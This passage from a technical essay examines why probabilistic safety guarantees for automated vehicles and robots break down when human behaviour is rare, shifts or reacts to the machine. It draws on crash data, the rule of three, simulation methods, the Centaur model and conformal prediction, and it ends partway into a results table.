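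An example with invented numbers shows why the two measures differ. The image of a vehicle of width W, at distance d and approaching at speed v, grows at a rate of about Wv/d². Suppose that a driver always brakes half a second after this rate reaches 0.02 radians per second, and that the vehicle ahead is 1.8 metres wide and 60 metres away when the conflict begins. If the gap closes at 5 metres per second, looming reaches the threshold at 21 metres, and the driver brakes 8.3 seconds after the conflict begins. If it closes at 15 metres per second, looming reaches the threshold at 37 metres, and the driver brakes after 2.1 seconds. The driver follows the same rule in both cases, but the reaction time measured from the start of the conflict is about four times as long in the first case as in the second.

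A model with a constant τ measured from the start would be badly wrong in at least one of these cases. A rule based on looming carries over better because, like the crossover model, it describes the relation between the person and the changing scene. But data from crashes and near-crashes leave out drivers who slowed early and never came close to a collision, and looming is a poor cue when the threat is a car approaching from the side.

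*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general rule: people respond once events differ enough from what they expected. It fits a simple version of this rule to recorded crashes and near-crashes. The approach can cover many kinds of conflict, but the modeller has to specify what each driver expected, which is another hidden state.

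### Adding context to the model

If behaviour depends on context, the obvious remedy is to make context an input, which means replacing P(u | x) with P(u | x, z). This can help a great deal, even if the machine measures z imperfectly. Suppose that a camera classifies the operator in the opening example as attentive or distracted and is right 90% of the time in both conditions. When operators are distracted 30% of the time and the camera classifies one as attentive, the probability that this operator is really distracted is

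0.30 × 0.10 / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.045.

The probability of a missed prompt is then 0.0032, back within the 1% limit. If the machine prompts only operators whom the camera classifies as attentive, the limit holds until operators are distracted about 67% of the time, compared with 18% without the camera. However, the machine must manage without the operator whenever the camera detects distraction. The calculation assumes that the camera stays 90% accurate on the new route, including at night or when operators wear sunglasses.

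The number of cases grows quickly with more variables, and each case needs its own observations. Suppose a designer describes a takeover using the influences Zhang and colleagues found, with three levels of urgency, three types of request, and a yes or no for each of handheld device use, another visual task and recent practice. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 cases. Adding four more yes-or-no variables, such as darkness, rain, fatigue and a passenger, raises the number to 1,152.

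Designers can avoid most of this growth by assuming that influences add up. For the first 72 cases, such a model needs only eight numbers: a baseline and one adjustment for each level other than the default. But it cannot represent influences that make each other worse. Suppose a second alert and a heavy control column each delay a pilot by one second on their own, but together cause an eight-second delay because the pilot starts on the wrong checklist. The additive model would predict only two seconds. The research that the NTSB reviewed suggests that these interactions are real, because several competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental resources and narrow attention to a few of them. Such interactions are also most likely in emergencies, where data are scarcest.

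Engineers can reduce the number of cases more safely by using their knowledge of the machine. Ten alerts that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and a literal reading of the NTSB's phrase "all possible flight deck alerts and indications" would require testing every one. If engineers instead list the faults that can produce a hazard and work out which alerts each fault sets off, they may find only a dozen or two patterns that need testing with pilots. The combination of MCAS, stick shaker and disagreeing instruments would have been on such a list, because a single faulty sensor causes all of them. This method does not cover the state of the crew or several unrelated faults at once.

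The crew's state is the harder part. In *Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS*, a summary of a research programme on people who operate automated systems, Oishi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that analysis and control require a model of how the person's cognitive state changes. They want computationally tractable models of individuals, verification before operation, and monitoring during it. The distraction example supports them in principle, because more data on the average would not have shown what happens on a duller route. But a richer model adds assumptions about how attention changes over time and how well sensors can detect it, and the guarantee will depend on those too.

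A simple calculation can help a designer choose which variables deserve the effort. With two conditions, a change in their mix alters the average by

(change in the share of time) × (difference in failure probability).

In the opening example this is 0.25 × 0.049, or about 0.012, which alone exceeds the 1% limit. A condition that greatly affects behaviour but always takes up the same share of time causes no error in the average, nor does one whose share varies widely but which hardly affects behaviour. Designers can often estimate both factors roughly before collecting much data, for example by asking operators how their shifts differ and running a small simulator trial of each condition.

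Designers can also reduce the risk without changing the human model. If the machine can stop itself safely in 90% of the cases where the operator misses a prompt, the probability of an unsafe outcome falls to 0.005 for distracted operators and 0.0001 for attentive ones. The 1% limit then holds even if every operator is always distracted, provided the automatic stop works equally well in the situations where people fail to respond.

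## Scarce data and rare behaviour

Rare actions can undermine a guarantee even when the people and the task stay the same. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out in front of a car at a crossing, both in the recorded data and after deployment. A model that predicts nobody will step out is correct for 99.99% of pedestrians, but all of its errors involve someone in danger.

Scores based on probabilities hardly expose this error either. The usual one is the *negative log-likelihood*, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. Lower is better. If a model puts the chance of stepping out at one in a million instead of one in 10,000, it understates the danger a hundredfold, but its average score worsens by only

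0.0001 × ln(100) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00036.

A model that predicts ordinary walking slightly better can easily make up that difference and win the comparison.

### Highway driving filmed by drone

Suppose a planner limits the probability of a safety violation to 1 in 1,000 for every ten-second interval. That allows about one violation every three hours of driving. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that cars need a limit of about 1 in 100 million, or one violation every 278,000 hours. They estimate from US crash statistics that human drivers do better than 1 in 10 million. In the research they reviewed, the strictest limit used with any human model was 1 in 1,000, and the strictest used with the noisy-rational model was 1 in 100.

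They tested whether such models could support stricter limits, using drone recordings of German highways. From each ten-second recording, the model received the first two seconds of a car's path and the positions and speeds of the cars around it. It then had to give a region that would contain the rest of the path with a stated probability. They counted a violation if the car left the region within two seconds, since a planner would have made a new prediction by then.

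Cheng and colleagues made the test as easy as they could. They kept only training recordings with surroundings similar to the test case and a path within two feet of the test path for the first two seconds. They also told the model which lane each driver was heading for, which no real car would know. The errors they found therefore arise without any distribution shift.

| Human model | What it assumes | Result |
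|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Departures from the expected path follow a bell curve | Roughly valid down to 1 in 100, highly inaccurate below that |
| Mixture of two to four Gaussians | Several bell curves, for example one per manoeuvre | No better for rare events |
| Noisy-rational | Better paths are exponentially more likely | Same as the Gaussian in this task |
| Quantile regression | No particular curve; it finds the smallest tube that holds the required share of recorded paths | Much better than the Gaussian above 1 in 10, but accuracy falls rapidly for stricter limits |

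The errors in rare events often reached several orders of magnitude. Cheng and colleagues did not fit the noisy-rational model separately, arguing that it becomes a Gaussian here because a path's value depends only on its distance from the best path. Their result does not cover every noisy-rational model, since one with a richer description of what drivers want would produce a distribution with a different shape.

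A Gaussian can appear to fit the data well and still greatly underestimate the probability of rare behaviour. Suppose that 999 drivers in 1,000 stay near the middle of their lane, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, and that the remaining one is distracted and wanders with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has a standard deviation of 0.252 metres, which implies that about 0.7 drivers in a million would be more than 1.25 metres from the middle. The true figure is about 210 in a million, 300 times as high. A thousand recordings would probably include no such departure, so the error wouldn't show up when the model was compared with the data.

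Widening the margin is impractical. When Cheng and colleagues drew the region for a limit of about 1 in 10 million, it extended into the neighbouring lanes and left other cars almost no room to drive alongside.

### How much data a strict limit needs

Quantile regression avoids assuming the wrong curve, but it can locate rare events only if the data include them. Cheng and colleagues varied the amount of data and recorded the strictest limit at which the predicted regions were still accurate. Ten times as much data allowed a limit about ten times as strict. If this trend holds, a limit of 1 in 100 million would require data from trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

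The exact figure is uncertain because it extends a straight line far beyond the data. A theorem from learning theory supports the trend, however. To learn a boundary that new cases cross with probability at most δ, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

(1/δ) · ln(1/δ) + d/δ,

where d measures how flexible the boundary is.

A designer who knows which probability distribution the behaviour follows needs far less data. Cheng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 artificial data points drawn from a Gaussian, and it predicted rare violations well. When they added irregular noise to the points, the fitted Gaussian predicted about a tenth of the violations that occurred, and more training data did not help. A designer can confirm that a distribution describes rare behaviour correctly only by observing that behaviour.

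Another method, *scenario optimisation*, draws a region around all the matching recordings and gives a proven bound on how often a new case will fall outside it. In tests, the bound overestimated that rate, erring on the side of safety, but even with 40,000 matched trajectories it fell only to about 1 in 10,000.

If two independent sensors each fail once in 10,000 intervals, both fail together once in 100 million, so neither has to be this reliable on its own. Cheng and colleagues accept this reasoning for sensors but reject it for predictions of human behaviour, because the errors are not independent. Two predictors trained on the same recordings are likely to miss the same swerve. An emergency manoeuvre is a better backup because it does not depend on the prediction being right. If braking or steering avoids a collision in 99.9% of the cases where a driver leaves the predicted region, a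 limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of leaving it is enough. That limit is still ten times stricter than the 40,000 trajectories could support. Cheng and colleagues propose replacing some of the probabilities with contracts, which are rules of behaviour that road users must obey.

### The rule of three

A tester can also ignore the human model, run the finished car and count failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

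(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. For example, the earlier test of a safety monitor had 20 roundabout interactions without a collision, which rules out only collision rates above about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

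For 1 in 100 million per ten-second interval, n is 300 million intervals, or about 833,000 hours of driving without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 1.3 million hours. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system does not change. Neighbouring intervals on one drive share the same driver ahead, weather and road, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

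At 100 kilometres per hour, 833,000 hours is about 83 million kilometres, less than a ten-thousandth of the trillions in the projection. The rule of three estimates only the failure rate of one fixed system, averaged over everything it meets. A planner that relies on predicted regions needs an accurate boundary for each kind of situation, such as a truck merging ahead or a car braking behind. If there are 10,000 kinds and each needs its own 300 million examples, the total is 830 billion kilometres. The true total would be higher, because placing a boundary takes more examples than checking an existing one.

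### Driverless fleets

A fleet today can reach 833,000 hours. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is 13.6 million hours, or 4.9 billion ten-second intervals. The table uses the same speed to convert the crash rates of Waymo and of human drivers in the same areas.

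| Crashes | Fleet, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Fleet, per 100 million intervals | Human drivers, per 100 million intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 3.7 | 21 |

The fleet meets a limit of one failure per 100 million intervals if only serious injuries count as failures, but not if all injuries do. The company's percentages imply that the fleet had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Three crashes in that distance put the rate below 0.16 per 100 million intervals with 95% confidence. All these figures include crashes that were not the fleet's fault.

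This is strong evidence that the cars do better than the average human driver on these streets. Waymo did the analysis itself, although it used legally required crash reports and published the data. The comparison leaves out freeways, the cities have little snow, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes. Even if no one had died, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

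The figures also combine many versions of the software, while the rule of three applies to one fixed system. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a new version running on every car would take about four weeks to cover 833,000 hours, while sharing the road with the public throughout.

The fleet's record is less informative about individual situations. Over 271 million miles, the fleet had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, and human drivers would have had about 13. Even over that distance, the difference is not statistically significant. A designer who wants an accurate limit on how often oncoming drivers cross the centre line has even less data. A trillion kilometres is about 2,300 times the distance the fleet has driven. Its cars also record several other road users' trajectories per kilometre, but even with ten, a trillion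 kilometres would be 230 times what the fleet has recorded.

A car that predicts rare human behaviour poorly may still avoid collisions because it brakes well, keeps its distance or drives slowly. A low crash rate therefore does not show that its human model is accurate.

### Simulation and deliberate sampling

Simulated miles cost much less than real ones. In February, Waymo (2026) said that its software had driven billions of miles in simulation, compared with nearly 200 million on real roads. Engineers can use simulation to test the software in situations they already know to be dangerous. Estimating how often those situations occur, however, requires a model of how people behave. If the model's pedestrians never step into the road, the simulation will show no collisions with them, however many miles it covers.

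*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that the time to collision falls below a chosen threshold, given an assumed distribution P₀ of traffic conditions and other drivers' behaviour. The estimate depends on P₀, so even a precise one is of little use if P₀ is wrong.

Simulators can find rare events faster by *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then corrects for it. Suppose a simulator draws each situation X from a more dangerous distribution Q instead of P. The collision probability under P is then the average, over the runs, of

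1(collision) × P(X)/Q(X),

where 1(collision) is 1 if the cars collide and 0 if they don't. For an event with probability one in a million, plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to get within 10% of the answer. If Q makes the event happen in a tenth of the runs and every such run has the same weight, 900 runs are enough. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applies this method to drivers who cut in ahead of an automated car.

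The correction uses P, which contains the human model. If people step out once in 10,000 crossings and the model's figure is one in a million, importance sampling will quickly and precisely produce a collision probability a hundred times too low. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), the variance of importance sampling can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most testers use it only for short scenes with few moving objects. If each variable multiplies the variance by 1.1, a hundred variables multiply it by almost 14,000.

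Another approach is to make simulated crashes resemble real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a generator whose mix of crash types closely matches real crash records. Developers can then train planners on a realistic range of accidents. But the mix only gives the probability of each type once a crash has occurred, and checking a collision limit requires the probability that a crash occurs at all.

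### Learned traffic simulators

Many recent simulators learn the behaviour of road users from recordings instead of using rules written by engineers. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a common test of their realism. For each scene, a simulator must generate 32 possible eight-second futures with up to 128 road users (*ECoSim*, 2026). The score, from 0 to 1, measures how probable the recorded movements are, judging by the simulated futures, on nine features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions.

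Learned simulators do better on this test than older ones. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO, which uses explicit models of traffic, a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version. On the 2025 version, a learned simulator called SMART-R1 scored 0.7855, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). The two versions may not be strictly comparable. SUMO is easier to interpret, though, and needs less computation.

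A higher realism score does not always mean safer or more sensible behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares simulated drivers that learned mainly by practising against each other with a simulator trained on 52 days of human driving. The simulator trained on human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a worse collision rate. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), a method that reduced collisions, traffic violations and driving off the road also lowered the realism score. The researchers explain that the score mainly rewards similarity to the recorded paths.

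A sample of 32 futures also shows little about rare events. If none of them contains a particular action, the action's probability in that scene could still be as high as about 9%, by the rule of three. Running the simulator longer would narrow this range, but the estimate would still apply only to simulated people, who may take the action more or less often than real people do.

Planners also need predictions of how people will respond to manoeuvres that no recorded car made. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, distinguishes matching the statistics of real traffic from producing plausible reactions to whatever the automated car does. A simulator can match the statistics without producing plausible reactions, which matters most for the rarely recorded manoeuvres that an optimising planner tends to choose.

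### Centaur

Data on human behaviour in general are plentiful, so a model trained on many tasks might predict behaviour in a new task for which data are scarce. The best-known attempt is Centaur, presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They rewrote the records of 160 psychological experiments as text, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, and trained a small set of additional parameters to predict each choice.

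Centaur was first tested on participants whose data had been kept out of its training. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur assigned people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It did better than the specialised model in all but one experiment.

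The more demanding tests used new tasks. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar experiment with magic carpets. In another, people chose among three options instead of the two in the closest training experiments.

| Test (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
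| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur clearly transfers something from one task to another. The specialised models were weak baselines, because Binz and colleagues had fitted them to the nearest older experiment and did not adjust them for the new one. Guessing at random among three options would have scored 1.10, only slightly worse than the specialised model's 0.98.

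Critics dispute what Centaur has learned. Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of its advantage comes from patterns in each person's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat them. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University removed the task instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks tested, although it was following neither the task nor the order. Its predictions were better with the original instructions, so it makes some use of them.

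This dependence on earlier choices is a serious limitation for a planner. A car usually meets a pedestrian for the first time, so it has only a few seconds of observed walking and no record of how that person crossed other roads.

Planners also have to predict several steps ahead, without observed human choices to correct their predictions along the way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is harder than predicting the next choice. In one task, a person chooses between two options, and halfway through, the better option becomes the worse one. A model that always repeats the person's last choice predicts most choices correctly and misses only the switch. But when the model has to generate the choices itself, it never switches. A pedestrian model that always predicts no change has the same fault, since it is correct while the person waits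 on the kerb but never predicts that they will step off.

When Centaur generated its own choices in this task, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the worse option to the end. It also failed to reproduce human behaviour in a second task from its training data, the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like rewards and exploration in the horizon task, but Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better option as the trials went on. In a card-sorting test outside the training data, a specialised model did better than Centaur at both prediction and generation.

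Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports wildly implausible behaviour after simple changes to experiments, and a news report by O'Grady (2025) mentions superhuman reaction times and memory for digits. An operator model that reacts faster than any person would make a takeover look safer than it is. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, and that it would fit almost any data with some statistical regularity. A planner can use predictions that have no theory behind them, but there is less reason to trust them in situations unlike the training data.

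Centaur may still help researchers form hypotheses. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate participants in fifty experiments, built theories from the results, and reports that such theories can generalise to people. A designer could use Centaur to suggest which prompts or alerts might confuse operators, then test them with real operators. Its training data limit this use. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) notes that the data come mostly from Western, educated populations and exclude experiments that cannot be put into words, which would include steering a car.

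A model's average accuracy, even on new tasks, does not establish an upper limit on how often people take a rare action. To test such a limit, a designer has to collect new recordings and count how often people do what the model treats as almost impossible. If nobody does, about 300 independent cases support a limit of 1%, and about 300 million support a limit of 1 in 100 million. The number of cases needed is the same whether the model has 70 billion parameters or consists of a single reaction time.

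## Calibrated prediction regions and changes in behaviour

A designer can also use new recordings to measure how far a human model's predictions miss, and then keep the machine at least that far from a person's predicted position. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing a distance that is large enough with a stated probability. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that uses this method, with a collision guarantee that does not require the human model to be correct.

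### Ranking past errors

The designer can start with any predictor of pedestrians' paths, from a neural network to a rule that everyone keeps walking at their present velocity. After building it from some of the recorded walks, the designer takes N others, shows the predictor the beginning of each, and measures the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions over the next five seconds. This gives one error per walk. The designer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank

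⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the allowed probability of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. That error becomes the radius r of a tube around each new predicted path.

With N = 99 and α = 0.05, r is the 95th smallest error. If nothing distinguishes the new pedestrian's walk from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no larger than r and the pedestrian stays inside the tube.

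If the formula gives a rank of N + 1, no recorded error has that rank, so no finite radius gives the guarantee. A finite radius requires N + 1 to be at least 1/α, so a limit of 5% needs at least 19 recorded walks and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999.

If a collision means a distance of less than 0.5 metres, the planner must keep the car at least 0.5 + r metres from the pedestrian's predicted position at every moment. A pedestrian who is within r metres of that position is then at least 0.5 metres from the car.

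This argument depends only on how the errors rank by size, so the shape of their distribution doesn't matter, unlike in the Gaussian models of highway driving. A bad predictor makes large errors, which widen the tube and make the car drive too cautiously, but the 95% guarantee still holds.

The argument needs *exchangeability*, which means the calibration walks and the new one could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent walks by people from the same population meet this condition. If the calibration walks come from office workers and the new one from a child leaving school, the child's error is more likely to be among the largest. Successive video frames of the same walk do not count as separate cases, so ten thousand frames of 99 people still provide only 99 errors.

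Lindemann and colleagues calculate a separate radius for each future moment and divide α equally among the moments. With α = 0.05 and 20 moments, each gets 0.0025, which requires at least 399 walks. Scoring each walk by its worst moment, as in the example above, avoids this division.

The tube also keeps the planner from exploiting errors in the model. The designer fixes the tube before the planner compares any plans, and the pedestrian takes the same path whichever plan the planner chooses, so the 95% guarantee holds for all the plans at once. But this works only if the car's movements do not change how people behave. Lindemann and colleagues state this assumption and argue that it holds approximately for a car that drives conservatively and in a socially acceptable way.

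### What the 95% leaves out

The 95% is an average over all pedestrians. Suppose that 10% of them are children, and that the tube contains 99% of adults' paths but only 59% of children's. The average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95, so the guarantee holds even though 41% of children's paths leave the tube. To protect children equally well, the designer has to record enough children's paths and calibrate on them separately.

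The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of recordings. If the 99 people recorded are unusually predictable, the tube will be too narrow for later pedestrians. About one set of 99 walks in twenty produces a tube that contains fewer than 91% of future paths. A designer with only one set can use a stronger guarantee. For example, if r is the largest of 299 errors, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of future pedestrians will leave the tube, which is a form of the rule of three.

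The guarantee applies only if the planner finds a plan that stays outside every tube. On a busy pavement there may be no such plan, in which case the robot stops. Frequent replanning makes this less likely, because predictions for the next second are more accurate than predictions for ten seconds ahead, so they need smaller regions.

### Changes from outside

When a school lets out or fog comes down, people's behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to the car, and the old prediction errors no longer represent the new ones. *Robust conformal prediction* widens the tube to allow for this. The designer chooses an *ambiguity set*, here all error distributions within a stated distance of the calibration distribution, and makes the tube large enough for every one of them.

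If the distribution may change by up to d in total variation, the rank becomes ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α + d)⌉. With 99 walks, α = 0.05 and d = 0.03, the designer takes the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. With d = 0.05 the rank is 100, but there are only 99 errors, so there is no finite radius. The same happens whenever d is at least as large as the failure probability α. The operators on the dull shift differed from their model by 0.114, and a change of that size would leave no finite radius for a failure limit of 5% or even 10%.

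Other distances measure how far the errors move instead of how many cases change. If every error might grow by up to 0.2 metres, the designer adds 0.2 metres to the radius, however strict the limit is.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep this margin small by first matching the calibration data to the situation. They assume the machine can observe some variable, such as traffic density or visibility, that indicates how behaviour has changed. They train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on recordings made at various values of the variable. During operation, the machine measures the variable and uses the model to generate several hundred prediction errors typical of the current value. The planner ranks these synthetic errors in the usual way and adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real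 ones.

The guarantee depends on the size of that difference, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge nobody can know without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings made in the new situation, or calculate a bound on it from the diffusion model's accuracy on recordings it was not trained on. If they have no recordings from the new situation, they pool recordings from the most similar situations.

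The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a car had to pass an obstacle coming towards it in its own lane while another obstacle moved along the other lane. In ten test environments, the obstacles were slightly faster than in the original calibration data, and their destinations lay progressively further to the side. The observed variable was the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period. The diffusion model had been trained on five of these environments. The target was 90% coverage, where the obstacles' paths stay inside the predicted regions 90% of the time.

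When the car followed a single plan from start to finish, calibrating on the original data led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on synthetic data without the margin led to some. With synthetic data and the margin, the car was almost perfectly safe and coverage met the target in all ten environments. Replanning reduced collisions even for the methods whose prediction regions missed too often.

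This is good evidence that synthetic data alone are not enough, but the test suited the method, because the shift was largely sideways movement and the variable measured sideways speed. If a car measured only traffic density, which might be the same for office workers and schoolchildren, it would generate the wrong errors for one group, and the margin would have to cover the whole difference between the groups. A few recordings are also a weak basis for the margin, because the distance used in these tests depends on how far the most extreme errors move, and a small sample usually contains no extreme errors.

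Computing time is another difficulty. The planner alone took about 42 milliseconds per step. Planning and generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors together took less than 500 milliseconds. Rahaman and colleagues consider this feasible in real time, but their simulation updates the car's controls every 125 milliseconds.

*Adaptive conformal prediction* needs neither a diffusion model nor a well-chosen variable. The software widens the region whenever a person leaves it and narrows it slightly whenever they stay inside, by changing the failure probability it uses at each step:

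αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + g(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the person left the region and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and g = 0.02, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.019 and a success raises it by 0.001, so nineteen successes cancel one miss. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applies this idea to planning around moving agents. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the resulting regions to build a shield, which blocks unsafe actions while the planner runs.

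In the long run, about 5% of the regions miss, however people behave. But as Rahaman and colleagues point out, this average does not guarantee safety at any particular moment. A car could go 950 steps without a miss, then have 50 in a row when the school lets out, and still average 5%. At ten steps a second, those 50 misses last five seconds, which is long enough for a collision.

### Changes caused by the machine

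All the methods so far assume that people's behaviour does not depend on the car's, but a pedestrian who walks in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a cautious car, find that they walk predictably, and choose a tube with a small radius. The planner then lets the car drive faster and pass closer to pedestrians. They start to hesitate or turn back, so the recordings used to choose the radius no longer describe them. The engineers can record again, but the new data will give a different radius and so a different plan, which will change pedestrians' behaviour again.

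Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. Game-theoretic models of drivers are meant to predict such reactions. The alternative is to deploy a plan, measure how people react, and adjust the plan in stages.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this with a guarantee for every stage. The first plan uses a radius r large enough to be certainly safe. The machine carries out this plan many times, and the designer measures how far people stray from a fixed predicted path. Ranking these distances gives q, the radius that suits people's behaviour under the current plan.

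The next plan will change that behaviour, so its radius must be larger than q. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a known limit β on how strongly people react. If the machine's controls change by at most m at any moment, then no person's path moves by more than βm. The next radius therefore has to satisfy

r_next ≥ q + β × (largest change in the controls between the two plans).

The next plan depends on r_next, so the unknown radius appears on both sides. A computer can search for the smallest value that works. There is also a direct formula for planners whose controls change by at most L for each unit of change in the radius. With κ = βL, and provided that κ is less than 1,

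r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and r_next = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

Suppose a car starts with a radius of 2 metres, the recordings give q = 1 metre, and κ = 0.25. The formula gives a new radius of (1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2 metres. The radius has changed by 0.8 metres, so people's paths may shift by up to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres, which equals the margin the formula added to q.

Ideally, the radius settles at a value r* such that, when people respond to a plan made with r*, the recordings of their behaviour give r* again. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This factor is below 1 only if κ is less than 1/3. With κ = 0.25 it is 2/3, so the distance shrinks by at least a third each round. If κ is between 1/3 and 1, the plans remain safe under the stated assumptions, but the radius may never settle.

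### Simulations with a pedestrian and with quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. They deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. They aimed for 90% coverage and used 1,000 runs in each round. They compared their method with simpler ones that left out recalibration, the margin or both.

| Method | New calibration each round | Margin for people's reaction | Coverage |
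|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | At the target |
| Recalibration only | Yes | No | Near zero in early rounds, recovers once the radius settles |
| Margin only | No | Yes | Near zero |
| Neither | No | No | Near zero |

The full method settled at a radius of about 0.78. The two methods without recalibration used about 0.54, which allowed plans that scored better on the planner's objective but had no valid guarantee. Recalibration alone (second row) eventually finds a suitable radius, but the plans made before then rely on outdated data, which the margin is meant to account for.

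The near-zero coverage is less serious than it sounds because this simulated pedestrian leaves the tube by moving away from the car. Real pedestrians, however, sometimes freeze or run the wrong way. The experiment therefore shows that reactions can invalidate a prediction region, but it doesn't measure how often that would cause a collision.

In the second study, one quadcopter flew among five others, and each round used 200 runs for calibration. The radius started at 8 metres, and the first recordings gave 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, and by the fifth update it was about 1 metre. The quadcopter flew straighter and made better progress towards its goal, while coverage stayed above 90%.

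The chosen κ of 0.6 is well above 1/3, so the convergence theorem does not cover this study. The radius may have settled anyway because the factor in the proof is only 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 here, while the radius is shrinking. The larger factor applies only when the radius has to grow.

No collisions occurred with any of the methods in the quadcopter study, including those without the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in a group where all the others did too, and hardly changed their behaviour when the plan changed. The study shows that the method can safely reduce an overcautious radius, but it does not test whether the margin protects against strong reactions.

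### Iteration without a margin

Binny and Dixit also alternate between deploying a plan and recalibrating, but they start with no safety region. They limit how much the radius can change by mixing the old value with the newly measured one, instead of adding a margin for the next reaction. In most of their tests, the new value had a weight of 80% or 90%.

Repeated rounds lead to a single stable combination of plan and behaviour if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the measured radius changes when behaviour changes, and the second is how much behaviour changes when the radius changes. The probability guarantee applies only to the final plan.

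They tested this on simulated vehicles that had to cross a circular area without hitting each other. A run succeeded if the vehicle under test reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided. One version of the method kept the same predictor throughout, and another retrained it every round. The predicted regions were supposed to miss at most 15% of the time with two vehicles and at most 10% with three.

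| | Two vehicles: success | Collisions | Misses | Three vehicles: success | Collisions | Misses |
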